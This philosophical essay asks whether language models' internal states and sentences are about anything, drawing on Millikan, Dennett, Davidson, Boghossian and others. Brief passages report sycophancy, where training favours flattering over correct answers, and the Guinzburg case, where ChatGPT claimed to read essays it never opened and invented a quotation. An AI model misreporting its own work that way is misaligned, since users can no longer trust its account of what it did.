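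Jerry Fodor concluded that evolution can't settle whether frogs snap at flies or at small dark moving things. If nearly all the small dark moving things in the pond were flies, frogs that snapped at one also snapped at the other, and they survived equally well under either description. Kripke's problem about "plus" is similar, because a person's finite past use of the word fits many functions. In 1990 Millikan answered Kripke with the example of male hoverflies, which chase passing females by turning at an angle that depends on how fast the female's image crosses the eye. Someone could invent a rule that fits every past chase and differs only for a speed that no hoverfly has ever met. But the invented exception did nothing to help past hoverflies find mates, so it doesn't help explain why hoverflies fly as they do.

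This is a good answer to made-up rules like quus. It works less well for the frog, because each of the competing descriptions has a place in a sensible explanation. Food explains why the frog survived, and small dark movement explains why its tongue shot out. Perhaps a frog's brain state is too crude to match one English word rather than another. That would be tolerable for frogs, but a similar uncertainty about language models would leave open whether a model's state is about the city of Madrid or only the word "Madrid".

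### A duplicate with no past

A theory that relies on history has a strange consequence for things that have no history. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it has no thoughts and means nothing by its words, because it has never met the friends or learned a word from the things the word names. Teleosemantics implies the same conclusion, since nothing about the Swampman's brain is there because of what it did in the past.

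Many philosophers think this refutes the theory. The Swampman would give a lost driver correct directions, and it seems absurd to say that those directions weren't about any road. Millikan replied that she was describing what aboutness is in the actual world, much as chemists describe what water is. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical makeup wouldn't be water, and a coincidence that never happens is weak evidence about what thoughts are. The Swampman would also soon begin to learn, which would start to give its states a history.

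The reply is reasonable, but it limits what content can explain. Davidson and his copy would turn left at the same corner for the same physical reasons, so the content that only Davidson's brain states have can't be what makes him turn. On this theory, content instead explains how he came to have a brain that gets him home.

### Whether training gives a model's states a job

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) asked whether the vectors inside a language model could be about anything beyond text. They argue that some are, and they state two conditions for this in the version published in 2026. The problem descends from one that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. In Harnad's example, someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up any word, but each definition leads only to more Chinese words.

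Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding". In *referential grounding*, a system's representation of "dog" is connected to dogs. In *sensorimotor grounding*, it is connected to the system's stored sights and sounds of dogs, and in *relational grounding*, to other words such as "pet" and "furry". In *communicative grounding*, two speakers make sure they are using "dog" for the same thing, and *epistemic grounding* links the word to a store of facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the others connect representations to more representations. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts this point but argues that the problem they address remains unsolved.

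They associate relational grounding with Brandom's kind of theory and say it could account for logical words like "and" but for little else. That conclusion is somewhat hasty, because Sellars's account also includes transitions into and out of language. But a model that learns only from text doesn't make those transitions itself, so an inferentialist can't simply cite them to explain what the model's words are about.

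Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition is that an internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, even if only through a long chain of causes. A language model can easily meet this condition, since people write what they do about uranium partly because of what uranium is like, and the model learns from what they write. Most people also know of enriched uranium only from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a text-only model depends on other people for everything, whereas a person depends on them only for some things.

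The second condition is that the state must have persisted because it carries this information. This condition is harder to meet, because the immediate task in training is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for a further task where success depends on the world. Their main argument concerns tuning on human preferences. They imagine that judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one, and that a procedure then makes the chosen answers more probable.

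Suppose one state inside the model distinguishes capitals from other large cities. It helps the model answer "Canberra" instead of "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, so tuning preserves it. On this account, the state has the function of carrying information about which cities are capitals. If it later contributes to the answer "Sydney", it has failed to perform that function. A model that makes many mistakes can still have states with such functions, just as sperm have the function of fertilizing an egg even though most never do.

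Grindrod, who would rather apply Millikan's theory to public words than to a model's inner states, objects that fine-tuning is a marginal procedure. Models are already impressive before fine-tuning, so it would be odd if it determined whether they have aboutness. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness and aboutness are separate matters, since simple animals have states with content. This seems right, but the state that distinguishes capitals presumably existed before fine-tuning, which only preserved it. Their argument therefore depends on treating the preservation of a state as enough to give it a function.

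Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough on its own. People can describe one situation in a vast number of ways, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorizes sentences. Their best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found that its activations recorded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed the record of one square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that Othello is a special case because, unlike ordinary conversation, it has fixed rules and a sharp line between legal and illegal moves.

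They imagine a version of the Swampman case in which a network's random starting values happen to be exactly those of a fully trained model. The network would give the same answers as the trained model, but they hold that its states would represent nothing. Nobody will ever get a working model this way, so the case hardly affects existing systems. It does imply that researchers would have to know how a model was trained, as well as examine the model itself, to find out whether its states mean anything.

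Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that any model understands language, performs linguistic acts, is conscious or has a mind. They point out that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding what an edge is. They also think that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. If engineers connect a finished language model to a robot and never adjust the model based on what the robot does, its states keep the same functions. In a later summary of the paper, they add that a model's states might be about features of the world for which people have no concepts.

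### Truth, likelihood and approval

The main objection is that training doesn't select for truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues on teleosemantic grounds that the states of a pre-trained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward what people believe. This is the same problem as the frog's. If every judge believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would prefer the answer "Sydney", and tuning would favor a state that tracked their opinion over one that tracked the capital. In practice the judges are usually right about capitals, so their opinion and the truth coincide in training, as flies and small dark things do in the frog's pond.

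*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that people can freely alter both the training text and the ratings, so nothing guarantees that a model's states stay connected to the world. Truth and approval also differ in practice. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken view over a correct one, and that reward models learned the same preference.

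How serious this objection is depends on which theory of the frog is right. If a state represents whatever most directly triggered the reward, as Neander's approach suggests, the objection is strong, because the reward came from a judge's opinion. Millikan would look instead at the consumer, in this case the reader. Someone who reads that Madrid is the capital of Spain and travels there to visit an embassy benefits only if the sentence is true. If developers keep a model in use because people find its answers worth relying on, that benefit is part of why the model's states persist. But this makes readers part of the system that gives the states their content.

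A defender can also say that tracking the truth is often the best way to get approval. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that since tracking truth is useful in many contexts, models may well have learned to do it. This is plausible for capital cities, because judges who get them wrong will make different mistakes, and the truth is easier to learn than a scattered set of errors. It is less plausible for questions that most people get wrong in the same way.

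The objection is much weaker where no judge is involved. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its R1 model partly on mathematics problems with known answers and on programs that software could run and test. A program that crashes fails the test whatever anybody believes about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and the robot's own movements, so that some states persist because they help the robot act successfully. These are better examples than the Madrid sentence, where a state's history probably doesn't settle whether the state is about the city's status or about what people say of it.

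Whatever content a state gets in this way belongs to the system, not to its interpreters. Breeders selected pointers that stood still when they scented game birds, because hunters found this useful. The dog's state is still about the bird, and would be even if every breeder and hunter disappeared. Similarly, human judges can help to give a model's state its function without knowing that the state exists. But the state has meaning for the system only in a weak sense, as it does for the frog, which can't owe anyone a reason or retract a claim. Philosophers dispute whether a function of this kind creates a genuine norm.

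### The intentional stance

Dennett doubted that functions are ever as definite as Millikan needs them to be. His own theory begins with prediction. Someone trying to predict a chess computer's next move could, in principle, calculate the voltages in its circuits or study its program, but both would take far too long during a game. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out what a sensible player would do. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. For him, a system that people can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether it has them.

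In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett described a soft-drink machine in the United States with a device that enters a state, which he called Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Sometimes a metal slug of the right size also puts the device into Q, which is then an error. Panama had a coin, the quarter-balboa, that the device couldn't distinguish from an American quarter. If a traveler puts one into the machine in New York, state Q is again an error.

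Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where a company chooses it because it detects quarter-balboas. Nothing inside the device has changed, but Q now means that there is a quarter-balboa, and Q is an error if an American quarter triggers it. The meaning didn't change at any particular moment of the voyage, because the machine's job depends on what people use it for, and that was unsettled while it was in transit.

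Most people will accept this about a vending machine, but Dennett thought it was true of frogs too. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he imagined zookeepers who rescue frogs from a dying species and feed them by tossing food pellets past them. The frogs snap at the pellets and thrive. At first they seem to mistake the pellets for flies, but after many generations it would be more natural to say that their eyes detect pellets. Dennett denied that the mistake stops at a precise point, and he saw no reason to make an exception for human beings.

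Dennett denied that meaning is whatever an interpreter says it is. Somebody who treated Q as a sign of rain would make hopeless predictions about the machine. The pattern that makes one interpretation work better than another is there whether or not anyone notices it, so the meaning doesn't depend on any particular interpreter. Dennett also denied that the system has original intentionality in Searle's sense, because he held that nothing does, including people.

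The intentional stance works well on chatbots. Almost anyone would predict that a chatbot asked for the capital of Spain will answer "Madrid", by assuming that it knows the answer and is trying to help. But assuming that it is trying to write what people usually write gives the same prediction. The two assumptions give different predictions about popular misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains. If a model repeats these misconceptions, the second interpretation does better, and if it corrects them, the first does. An interpretationist can therefore treat the objection about truth and approval as an empirical question.

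### Interpreting each other about a shared world

Davidson demanded much more of a speaker. He started from *radical interpretation*, in which someone has to work out what the speakers of a completely unknown language mean by observing only what they say and when they say it. If they say the same thing whenever a rabbit runs by, she will guess that it is about rabbits, but her guess assumes that they have noticed the rabbit and are mostly right about such things. Davidson called this assumption the *principle of charity*. He thought that nobody could do without it, because if a speaker's words came out false on every interpretation, the interpreter would have no reason to think that they meant anything.

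In later work Davidson asked what makes a thought about the rabbit rather than something else in the chain of causes, such as the light reaching the speaker's eyes. His answer was *triangulation*. Two people react to the rabbit, and each also reacts to the other's reaction. The rabbit is the cause their reactions share, since different light reaches each person's eyes. When one reacts and the other doesn't, they can also come to see that one of them may be wrong. Davidson held that a creature has beliefs only if it understands that beliefs can be false, and that this understanding requires communication with others. By this standard the frog has no beliefs. People can decide whether it is responding to flies or to dark spots without the frog taking any part in the decision.

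A text-only chatbot fits badly into this picture because it and its user have no object in front of them to which they could both respond. In *Turing's Test* (1990), Davidson argued that an interrogator who sees only typed answers can't tell whether their source means anything, because the interrogator can't see how its words are connected to the world. A user and a model come closer to a triangle when the user photographs a bird, asks what it is and then disputes the answer by pointing out the shape of its beak. But Davidson would also ask whether the model treats the user as having a view of the same bird and, given what he said about the Swampman, whether it has a suitable history with birds.

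If a model met all these conditions, its words would have meaning for the model and not only for its users. Davidson's speakers interpret each other, so neither gets meaning from an interpreter who already has it. But neither can have meaning alone, and on this point Davidson is closer to Brandom than to Dennett.

### Whether language models pass

Cappelen and Dever argue that models already qualify. They start with ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They then appeal to connections between mental states. A system that answers a question has some view about the answer, and a system with views and aims has others that go with them. By following these connections, the observer eventually describes a whole mind. Like interpretation, this argument starts with the whole system's behavior rather than its parts, but Cappelen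 and Dever deny that it presupposes functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their causal roles.

Cappelen and Dever devote much of their case to answering skeptics. To those who say that a model is just a text predictor, they reply that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but nobody infers that he is *just* a basketball player. To those who point to models' absurd mistakes, they reply that children also give absurd answers, or refuse to answer because an imaginary friend told them to, and nobody doubts that children have thoughts. They also reject the claim that ChatGPT has only derived intentionality, so on their view its meaning is its own.

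These replies refute some bad arguments but leave the starting point open to dispute. Anyone can observe that ChatGPT output "Paris", but Searle or Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that it *understood* the question. Saying that we observe its understanding won't persuade them, since the owner of a vending machine could equally say that he saw it recognize a quarter.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) first ask whether a model's activations, the patterns of numbers inside it as it processes text, represent the world by having truth conditions. They argue that models do well by each of the leading theories of representation. Training meets the requirement of a selection process, and research on internal "world models" supports the idea that some activations share the structure of what they represent. For example, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) could read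 the approximate latitudes and longitudes of cities from the activations of the model Llama 2. Such a map isn't enough by itself, because the model might not use it. As with Othello-GPT, the stronger evidence comes from changing the map and seeing whether the model's answers change.

Goldstein and Levinstein then ask whether models have stable dispositions to act, which they think beliefs and desires require. *Interpretationists* such as Dennett and Davidson require behavior that can be explained as that of an agent with certain beliefs and desires. *Representationalists* also require inner states that function as beliefs and desires in producing that behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein found some promising evidence in games where a model must choose between moves, but judged it inconclusive on either view. They are confident that models represent the world but unsure whether models believe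 anything about it. If they are right, the representations belong to the model, but it may have no point of view from which to assert them.

They wrote about systems that did far less on their own than many do now. Developers now often combine one or more language models with memory, search tools and software that carries out actions. This gives an interpreter more behavior to explain, but makes it harder to say what is being interpreted. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content would belong to the base model, to a planning module or to the whole system over time. Someone who successfully predicts such a system by assuming that it wants to book a train to Madrid has found a pattern in the whole system's behavior, but may have learned nothing about what the model alone wants or means.

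## Whether having a standard of correctness is enough for intentionality

Brandom, Millikan and Davidson disagree about where standards of correctness come from, but they all connect being about something with being able to get it wrong. Concluding that symbols are about things *because* they are subject to such standards mixes two claims of different strength. The *necessity claim* is that whatever is about something has a standard of correctness. The *sufficiency claim* is that whatever has a standard of correctness is about something. Users can mark a chatbot's answer to a question about Spain right or wrong, but they need the sufficiency claim to infer from this that the answer is about Spain.

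### Thoughts that can't be wrong

The necessity claim fits beliefs and statements well but is harder to apply to desires. In *The Normativity of Content*, Boghossian (2003) imagines a man called Ebenezer who wants Al Gore to be the next president. The desire is about Gore, and only a Gore victory will satisfy it, but if Gore loses, Ebenezer hasn't made a mistake in wanting him to win. Someone who merely considers the thought that Gore will win, without believing it or hoping for it, doesn't make a mistake either. Similarly, the shopper's list in Anscombe's story needs no correction when the shopper forgets the butter.

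One way to save the necessity claim is to say that a desire has a standard if the world can match it or fail to match it, but then having a standard no longer means being right or wrong. Boghossian suggests another defense, that people can understand the other attitudes only through belief. Someone can want it to snow only if they believe that it isn't snowing or are unsure, so a person who didn't understand believing couldn't understand wanting either. The same seems true of being glad or sad that something has happened. All aboutness would then have some connection to belief, which can be correct or incorrect. Boghossian could not show that merely entertaining a thought also depends on belief, and he left the question open. The necessity claim is therefore safest when it covers only beliefs and statements.

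### From "correct" to "ought"

Even for statements, philosophers disagree about what having a standard involves. If it involves obligations, someone must have them. If a standard only sorts things into two groups, almost anything can have one.

Boghossian argued in 1989 that obligations of some kind come with meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) sets out the argument in two steps:

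1. If "green" means green for a speaker, it is correct for the speaker to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
2. Therefore, if "green" means green for a speaker, the speaker ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

The conclusion is too strong, since nobody can call every leaf in the world green. Changing "if and only if" to "only if" makes it too weak. On one natural reading, speakers then have no obligation to call a ripe tomato green, but they are still free to do so. Daniel Whiting, in *What is the Normativity of Meaning?*, uses "may" instead. In his version, if "red" means red, a speaker may apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is red. Speakers then don't have to describe anything, but they aren't allowed to call a blue thing red.

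Everyone in the dispute accepts step 1. Hattiangadi, whom Whiting quotes, thinks that having correctness conditions is what separates "the use of language from the making of mere noise". But she denies that this implies anything about what speakers ought to do or may do. "Correct" may only sort uses of "green" into true ones and false ones. Similarly, if an envelope exceeds a postal service's maximum size for letters, it doesn't meet the standard for a letter, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to have made it smaller. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue similarly in *Against Content Normativity* (2009) that the link between content and correctness conditions is "by itself normatively innocent". They also co-wrote the Stanford entry, so their position is relevant when reading it.

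These critics accept that people ought to choose their words with care, but they explain this by what speakers want. If it's raining, someone who wants to stay dry ought to take a coat, but that doesn't make rain normative. In the same way, a traveler who wants directions to the station ought to use a word that means station.

Whiting replies that the obligation holds whatever the speaker wants, although other obligations can outweigh it. A mother should call a blue object red if that is the only way to save her children's lives. Serious cases like this are a poor test, because they involve so many other duties. Suppose instead that two friends on a long drive amuse themselves by giving the wrong color for every car they pass, and neither cares about the truth. Hattiangadi holds that they have no obligation to get the colors right, while Whiting holds that they commit a small violation each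 time. Claudine Verheggen objects to Whiting that such a speaker chooses the word because of what it means, so nobody can criticize her use of the language.

Verheggen seems to be right, since the game would be no fun if "red" didn't mean red. Any duty a liar breaks probably comes from asserting something rather than from the meaning of the words. A novelist can write "The car was red" with the same meaning and break no duty if there was no red car. Whiting himself equates the norm he defends with a norm against asserting what is false, which makes it harder to show that the norm comes from meaning alone.

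Defenders can also reply with Gideon Rosen's distinction between being correct and having the feature that makes something correct. A pianist who plays certain notes in a certain order has given a correct performance of the *Moonlight Sonata*. Calling it correct adds that a performance of that piece should have these features. Perhaps "true" just describes the relation between a sentence and the world, and "correct" adds that the sentence should be this way. But both words would apply to exactly the same sentences, and the critics ask why a theory of meaning needs to add anything to "true".

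Boghossian has moved some way towards the critics. By 2003 he thought that meaning something by a word creates obligations only for speakers who have certain aims, such as telling the truth, whereas people ought to believe only what is true, whatever their aims. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, he still calls correctness normative, because to call a thing correct is to evaluate it against a standard, but he denies that this implies anything about what people ought to do. Suppose every departure board in a station shows the wrong platform. A traveler who believes the boards believes what she ought to, given her evidence, but there is still something wrong with her belief. This middle position suits symbols well, because a sentence can fall short of a standard without anyone failing in a duty, though whether to call that "normative" is partly a choice of words.

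Even if Boghossian's original argument had fully succeeded, it would have left the main question open. It aimed to show that obligations follow from meaning, whereas Sellars and Brandom need norms to be what gives words their meaning. Owning a dog brings a duty to feed it, but the duty doesn't make anyone the owner. The critics' objections to the argument don't refute Brandom either, because a theory on which words can be wrong has to explain error, and it might do so with norms that don't require speakers to tell the truth.

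### Norms that apply to someone who breaks them

People also apply standards other than truth to words. Whiting describes Mike, who sees a female fox, takes it for a male cat and calls it a vixen. His statement is true, but he seems to be misusing the word. Bekki sees a male cat, takes it for a female fox and calls it a vixen. She is wrong about the animal but uses the word correctly. Whiting still holds that truth is the standard that matters for the normativity of meaning, and thinks he can account for cases like Mike's.

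Alan Millar uses such cases to argue that speakers have commitments rather than obligations. On his view, someone who uses an English word takes part in a practice with rules and is committed to following them for as long as she takes part. If she thinks "arcane" means ancient, she will change her usage when she finds out it doesn't. It doesn't follow that she ought to use the word at all, since she could leave the practice. This is close to Brandom's account, and it avoids the implausible result that the friends in the car are breaking a rule of English.

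But if she regularly applies "arcane" to ancient things, a critic can say that the word simply means ancient when she uses it. *The Normativity of Meaning* (2014) answers that a word has its meaning because a norm *applies* to its use, whether or not the speaker follows it. Ice hockey's ban on jabbing opponents with a stick is a rule of this kind. It is part of what makes a game ice hockey, yet a player who breaks it is still playing ice hockey and will get a penalty. The rule for castling in chess is different, because a player who moves the king and rook in some other way hasn't castled at all. Words seem to work more like the hockey ban, since people can use a word wrongly and still be using that word.

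This answer needs an account of what makes a norm apply to someone who isn't following it. The rules of hockey presumably apply to a player because she joined the game. Clocks and calculators can't join anything, so norms must apply to them for some other reason.

### Knots, keys and clocks

The claim that having a standard of correctness is enough for intentionality is false as it stands. A climber who puts one strand of a figure-eight knot in the wrong place has tied it incorrectly, but the knot isn't about anything. Boghossian gives the further examples of dancing a dance and folding a folding bicycle, which people can do correctly or incorrectly even though neither is true or false.

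Having a standard of correctness isn't enough for intentionality, even if the standard depends on how some other thing is. That condition would separate "It's raining", which is right or wrong depending on the weather, from the knot, which seems to be wrong by itself. But it wouldn't exclude a key, which is right or wrong depending on the shape of a lock and yet isn't about the lock.

Chess moves are a more serious problem for Sellars, who compared a word's meaning to the role of a chess piece. A player who slides a bishop sideways has made an illegal move, and one who gives away her queen has made a bad one, but neither move is about anything. Chess has public rules and players who enforce them, and each move affects which later moves are possible. So public rules that link moves to one another are not enough to make a move about something. Sellars can answer that language also has steps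 from the world to words and from words to action. Suppose two friends agree that White may open with the king's pawn only when it is raining. The opening move now depends on the weather, and Black can object to it on a dry day. Calling the move a statement about rain would still be odd, though less so if players who saw it went outside to bring in the laundry and complained when they found that it wasn't raining.

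A clock that stopped at ten past three seems to be about the time, but only because people use it to tell the time. If a guest in a hotel lobby finds three working clocks labelled "Madrid", "New York" and "Tokyo" and moves each label to a different clock, all three become wrong without the guest touching the hands. A clock can also be right without working properly, as the stopped clock is twice a day, or work properly and always be wrong, as it would if someone had set it an hour fast. Mike's remark about the vixen is right by luck, like the stopped clock at ten past three.

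A pocket calculator's display is likewise about numbers because people use it that way. Children type 0.7734 and turn the calculator upside down to read "hello", and nothing in the circuits determines whether the display means the number or the greeting. People's use also sets the standard of correctness, since Kripke's argument about machines implies that the circuits alone can't make 5 the wrong answer to 68 + 57.

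The thermostat is harder to classify, because it does its job without anyone reading it. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. If someone puts a hot lamp next to it, the strip doesn't bend, and the rest of the room gets cold. The strip seems to have misrepresented the temperature to the heating system, much as a falling branch can lead a monkey to give a false alarm. But engineers chose the strip for this job, and Dretske held that instruments get their functions from people, unlike the brain states of a jay that has learned to avoid monarchs. Dennett was willing to attribute very simple beliefs to a thermostat, which Searle thought absurd.

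### Three relations to a standard

These cases involve at least three relations to a standard, though none of the philosophers above classifies them in quite this way.

- *Open to judgment*: others can judge the thing by the standard.
- *Shaped by correction*: someone built the thing to meet the standard, or selection or training favored what met it over what didn't.
- *Answerable*: the thing itself can owe reasons under the standard.

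| | Standard | Shaped by correction? | Answerable? | About anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The climber's retied knot | The pattern for that knot | Yes | No | No |
| A bishop's move | The rules of chess | Yes, through the player's training | No, but the player is | No |
| A stopped clock | The local time | Yes, when someone built it | No | The time, because people read it |
| A calculator's answer | Arithmetic | Yes, through the design of the circuits | No | Numbers, because people read it |
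| A thermostat's strip | The temperature of the room | Yes | No | Disputed |
| A speaker's claim that it's raining | The weather | Yes, through the speaker's upbringing | The speaker is | Yes |

All six are open to judgment. The knot and the calculator's answer also have the same entries for shaping and answerability, but only the calculator's answer is about anything. So a thing can be open to judgment and shaped by correction without having intentionality. If it does have intentionality, that may come from its users.

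Answerability looks more promising because it is sufficient for intentionality almost by definition. Anything that can owe reasons for a claim must be able to make claims, and claims are about things. For the same reason, answerability can't explain where aboutness comes from unless someone can describe answerability without mentioning claims. MacFarlane found this difficulty in Brandom's account of commitment.

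A person can also be answerable to one standard but not another for the same marks. *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* describes someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copy means something to an Egyptologist but nothing to the copyist, so the paper concludes that being conscious and having a goal are not enough for meaning. The copyist might still be answerable for the shapes. If an employer points out a missing bird, the copyist can explain the omission and draw the bird in, but can't defend or withdraw the inscription's claim that a pharaoh won a battle. A claim that something is answerable, or that correction shaped it, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the standard.

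### What each theory adds

For Dennett, being open to judgment as correct or incorrect is enough for intentionality if the judgment is part of a successful interpretation. The knot fails this test because supposing that it has beliefs doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, and the thermostat barely passes. Davidson adds that the speaker must be able to interpret others in return and understand that beliefs can be false, which brings his speakers close to being answerable.

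Millikan and Dretske start from the idea of a thing being shaped by correction, but they also require a particular kind of function. A heartbeat has a function but isn't about anything. On this approach, a thing with a function is about something only if its function is to inform or guide something else, as an alarm call's is. The knot's function is important to the climber, but it isn't of this kind.

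Brandom requires speakers to be answerable and to have inferential structure and social standing. The inferences determine what a speaker is answerable *for*, and a speaker has the standing when others treat her as bound by what she has said. Chess players have the standing, since an opponent can make them take back an illegal move. But they lack the inferential structure, because a move in ordinary chess isn't a reason to believe anything about the weather or to fetch the laundry.

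There may be something between shaping and answerability. In *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*, Ginsborg (2012) argues for an "ought" that neither gives speakers a reason to use a word nor depends on truth. As Whiting describes her view, a speaker uses an expression with an awareness that her use is appropriate. This could be true of a toddler who calls a tomato red but can't yet defend the remark. It would not be true of a clock, and it is unclear whether it could be true of a system that isn't conscious.

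Chisholm, Searle, and Horgan and Tienson think that none of these relations is enough. They hold that a thought or experience comes first, and that the standard follows from what the thought or experience is about. They can still accept the necessity claim for beliefs and statements, because a belief that it's raining will be wrong on a dry day whatever gave the belief its content. The examples of the knot and the key support their view insofar as they show that a standard alone doesn't produce aboutness. Their opponents can accept this and argue that a standard together with a suitable function or practice is enough.

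### Where the theories part over Madrid

Users can check "Madrid is the capital of Spain" against an atlas, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that users are judging a meaning they have read into the output, not one that it has. Training by correction also shaped the model that produced the sentence, but the model might resemble the copyist if training corrected its sentences more for form than for truth. Neither the users' judgments nor the training makes the model answerable for the sentence.

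Suppose the chatbot had instead output "Barcelona is the capital of Spain." Dennett would call this the chatbot's error if the most successful interpretation of the chatbot treats it as having beliefs about capitals. Millikan's answer would depend on whether the states that produced the sentence have the function of tracking capitals. Brandom would ask whether the chatbot is bound by the claim and can lose its right to make it. For Searle, the sentence would be false as English speakers understand it, but nobody would have made a mistake about Spain unless a user believed it.

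## Whether a language model's sentences have their ordinary meaning

Stone and Stojnić point out that three claims about chatbots are each plausible but can't all be true:

1. The text that chatbots produce is meaningful.
2. Text is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that meaning requires intentions and that chatbots have none, so they deny that chatbots' text is meaningful. Emily Bender and colleagues took a similar view in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", calling the meaning that readers find in such text an illusion. In recent work, Cappelen and Dever credit ChatGPT with intentions and so treat its text as meaningful. Stone and Stojnić instead deny that meaning requires intentions, whether the text comes from a person or a machine.

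Their reasons for doubting that chatbots have intentions come from how developers train them. A reward model scores text, and it may give certain words high scores whatever they express. For example, a chatbot might learn to begin every answer with "Yes". If a user writes, "Which is right, P or Q? I think it's P," it will reply "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right. Intending also seems to involve commitment. Someone who intends to catch the noon train stops considering plans that would make them miss it, whereas a system that looks for the highest-scoring text may have no such commitments. Still, a system could acquire something like intentions because they help it score well, so these reasons aren't proof. If text can be meaningful without intentions, we can know whether the Madrid sentence is true without settling whether chatbots have them.

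### What it takes to call an output false

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić use the conversation to argue that people who criticize chatbots already treat the text as meaningful. Guinzburg asked how ChatGPT would know which essays were best, and it replied that it would read them as an editor or agent would. She sent a link, and it called the essay "stunning" without opening it. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it said yes and quoted a phrase about Instagram that she had never written. It later said that it could usually read essays on Medium but had trouble with those on Substack. According to Stone and Stojnić, it hadn't read the Medium essays either.

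ChatGPT's statement that it was reading the essays was false only if the sentence meant that it was reading them and "them" referred to Guinzburg's essays. The error in the invented quotation also depends on meaning. A text search could show that the phrase wasn't in her essay, but its absence made the output wrong only because the output attributed the phrase to her. Researchers who say that a chatbot "hallucinates" also assume that its text makes claims about the world.

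This argument shows that people treat the text as meaningful, but they could be mistaken. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation, so they can say that ChatGPT produced meaningless strings that were likely to give Guinzburg false beliefs. That description is roundabout but coherent, and to reject it we need an account of how the text gets its meaning.

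### Conventions and those who are party to them

If a language model's sentences have their ordinary meaning, the most obvious source is the conventions of English. David Lewis gave the best-known account of conventions in *Convention* (1969) and revised it in "Languages and Language" (1975). One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To resume the call, one person had to call back while the other waited. Residents settled on having the original caller call back, though it would have worked just as well for the other person to do it.

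In Lewis's revised definition, a regularity in what people do or believe is a convention in a population if, with few exceptions:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone believes that the others conform to it;
- this belief gives each of them a good reason to conform;
- they prefer that everyone conform rather than everyone but one;
- some other regularity could have served the same purpose;
- all of this is common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

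Lewis treated a language as a pairing of strings of sounds or marks with truth conditions. Nobody uses most of the possible pairings. A population uses a particular language if it has a convention of *truthfulness and trust* in that language. People are truthful in English if they try not to utter sentences that are false in English. They are trusting in English if they expect others to be truthful in it, and so tend to believe what others say.

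A chatbot without beliefs or preferences can't be party to such a convention, but its behavior can still fall under one. Suppose an Oberlin resident had owned a telephone that automatically redialed after a call was cut off. The neighbors could have relied on it to call back, although it had no beliefs about them. Stone and Stojnić give the example of a chess program, whose outputs are legal or illegal chess moves even though it doesn't follow the rules intentionally. Similarly, the convention among English speakers gives "Madrid is the capital of Spain" its truth condition in English, and that condition doesn't depend on who or what produced the sentence. Chatbots may also affect the convention. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, argue that a community's usage can change when people take up phrases from chatbots, whether or not the outputs have content of their own.

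But we can't tell from Lewis's account which language a string belongs to. Suppose a wave leaves marks in the sand that look like "pie". The marks match an English word for a dish and a Spanish word for a foot, and nothing makes them one word rather than the other. If a child from Madrid had written them, they would probably be the Spanish word. So for a chatbot's strings to be English, they must have some connection to English that the wave's marks lack.

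### Words with a history

The history of the words may connect a language model's sentences to the things they seem to be about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare ants whose trail in the sand looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with Luke, a logic student who texts the same sentence to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

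Luke's beliefs can't explain the difference. He has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was false. If "Peano" in his message referred to whoever best fitted his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that it refers to Peano because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

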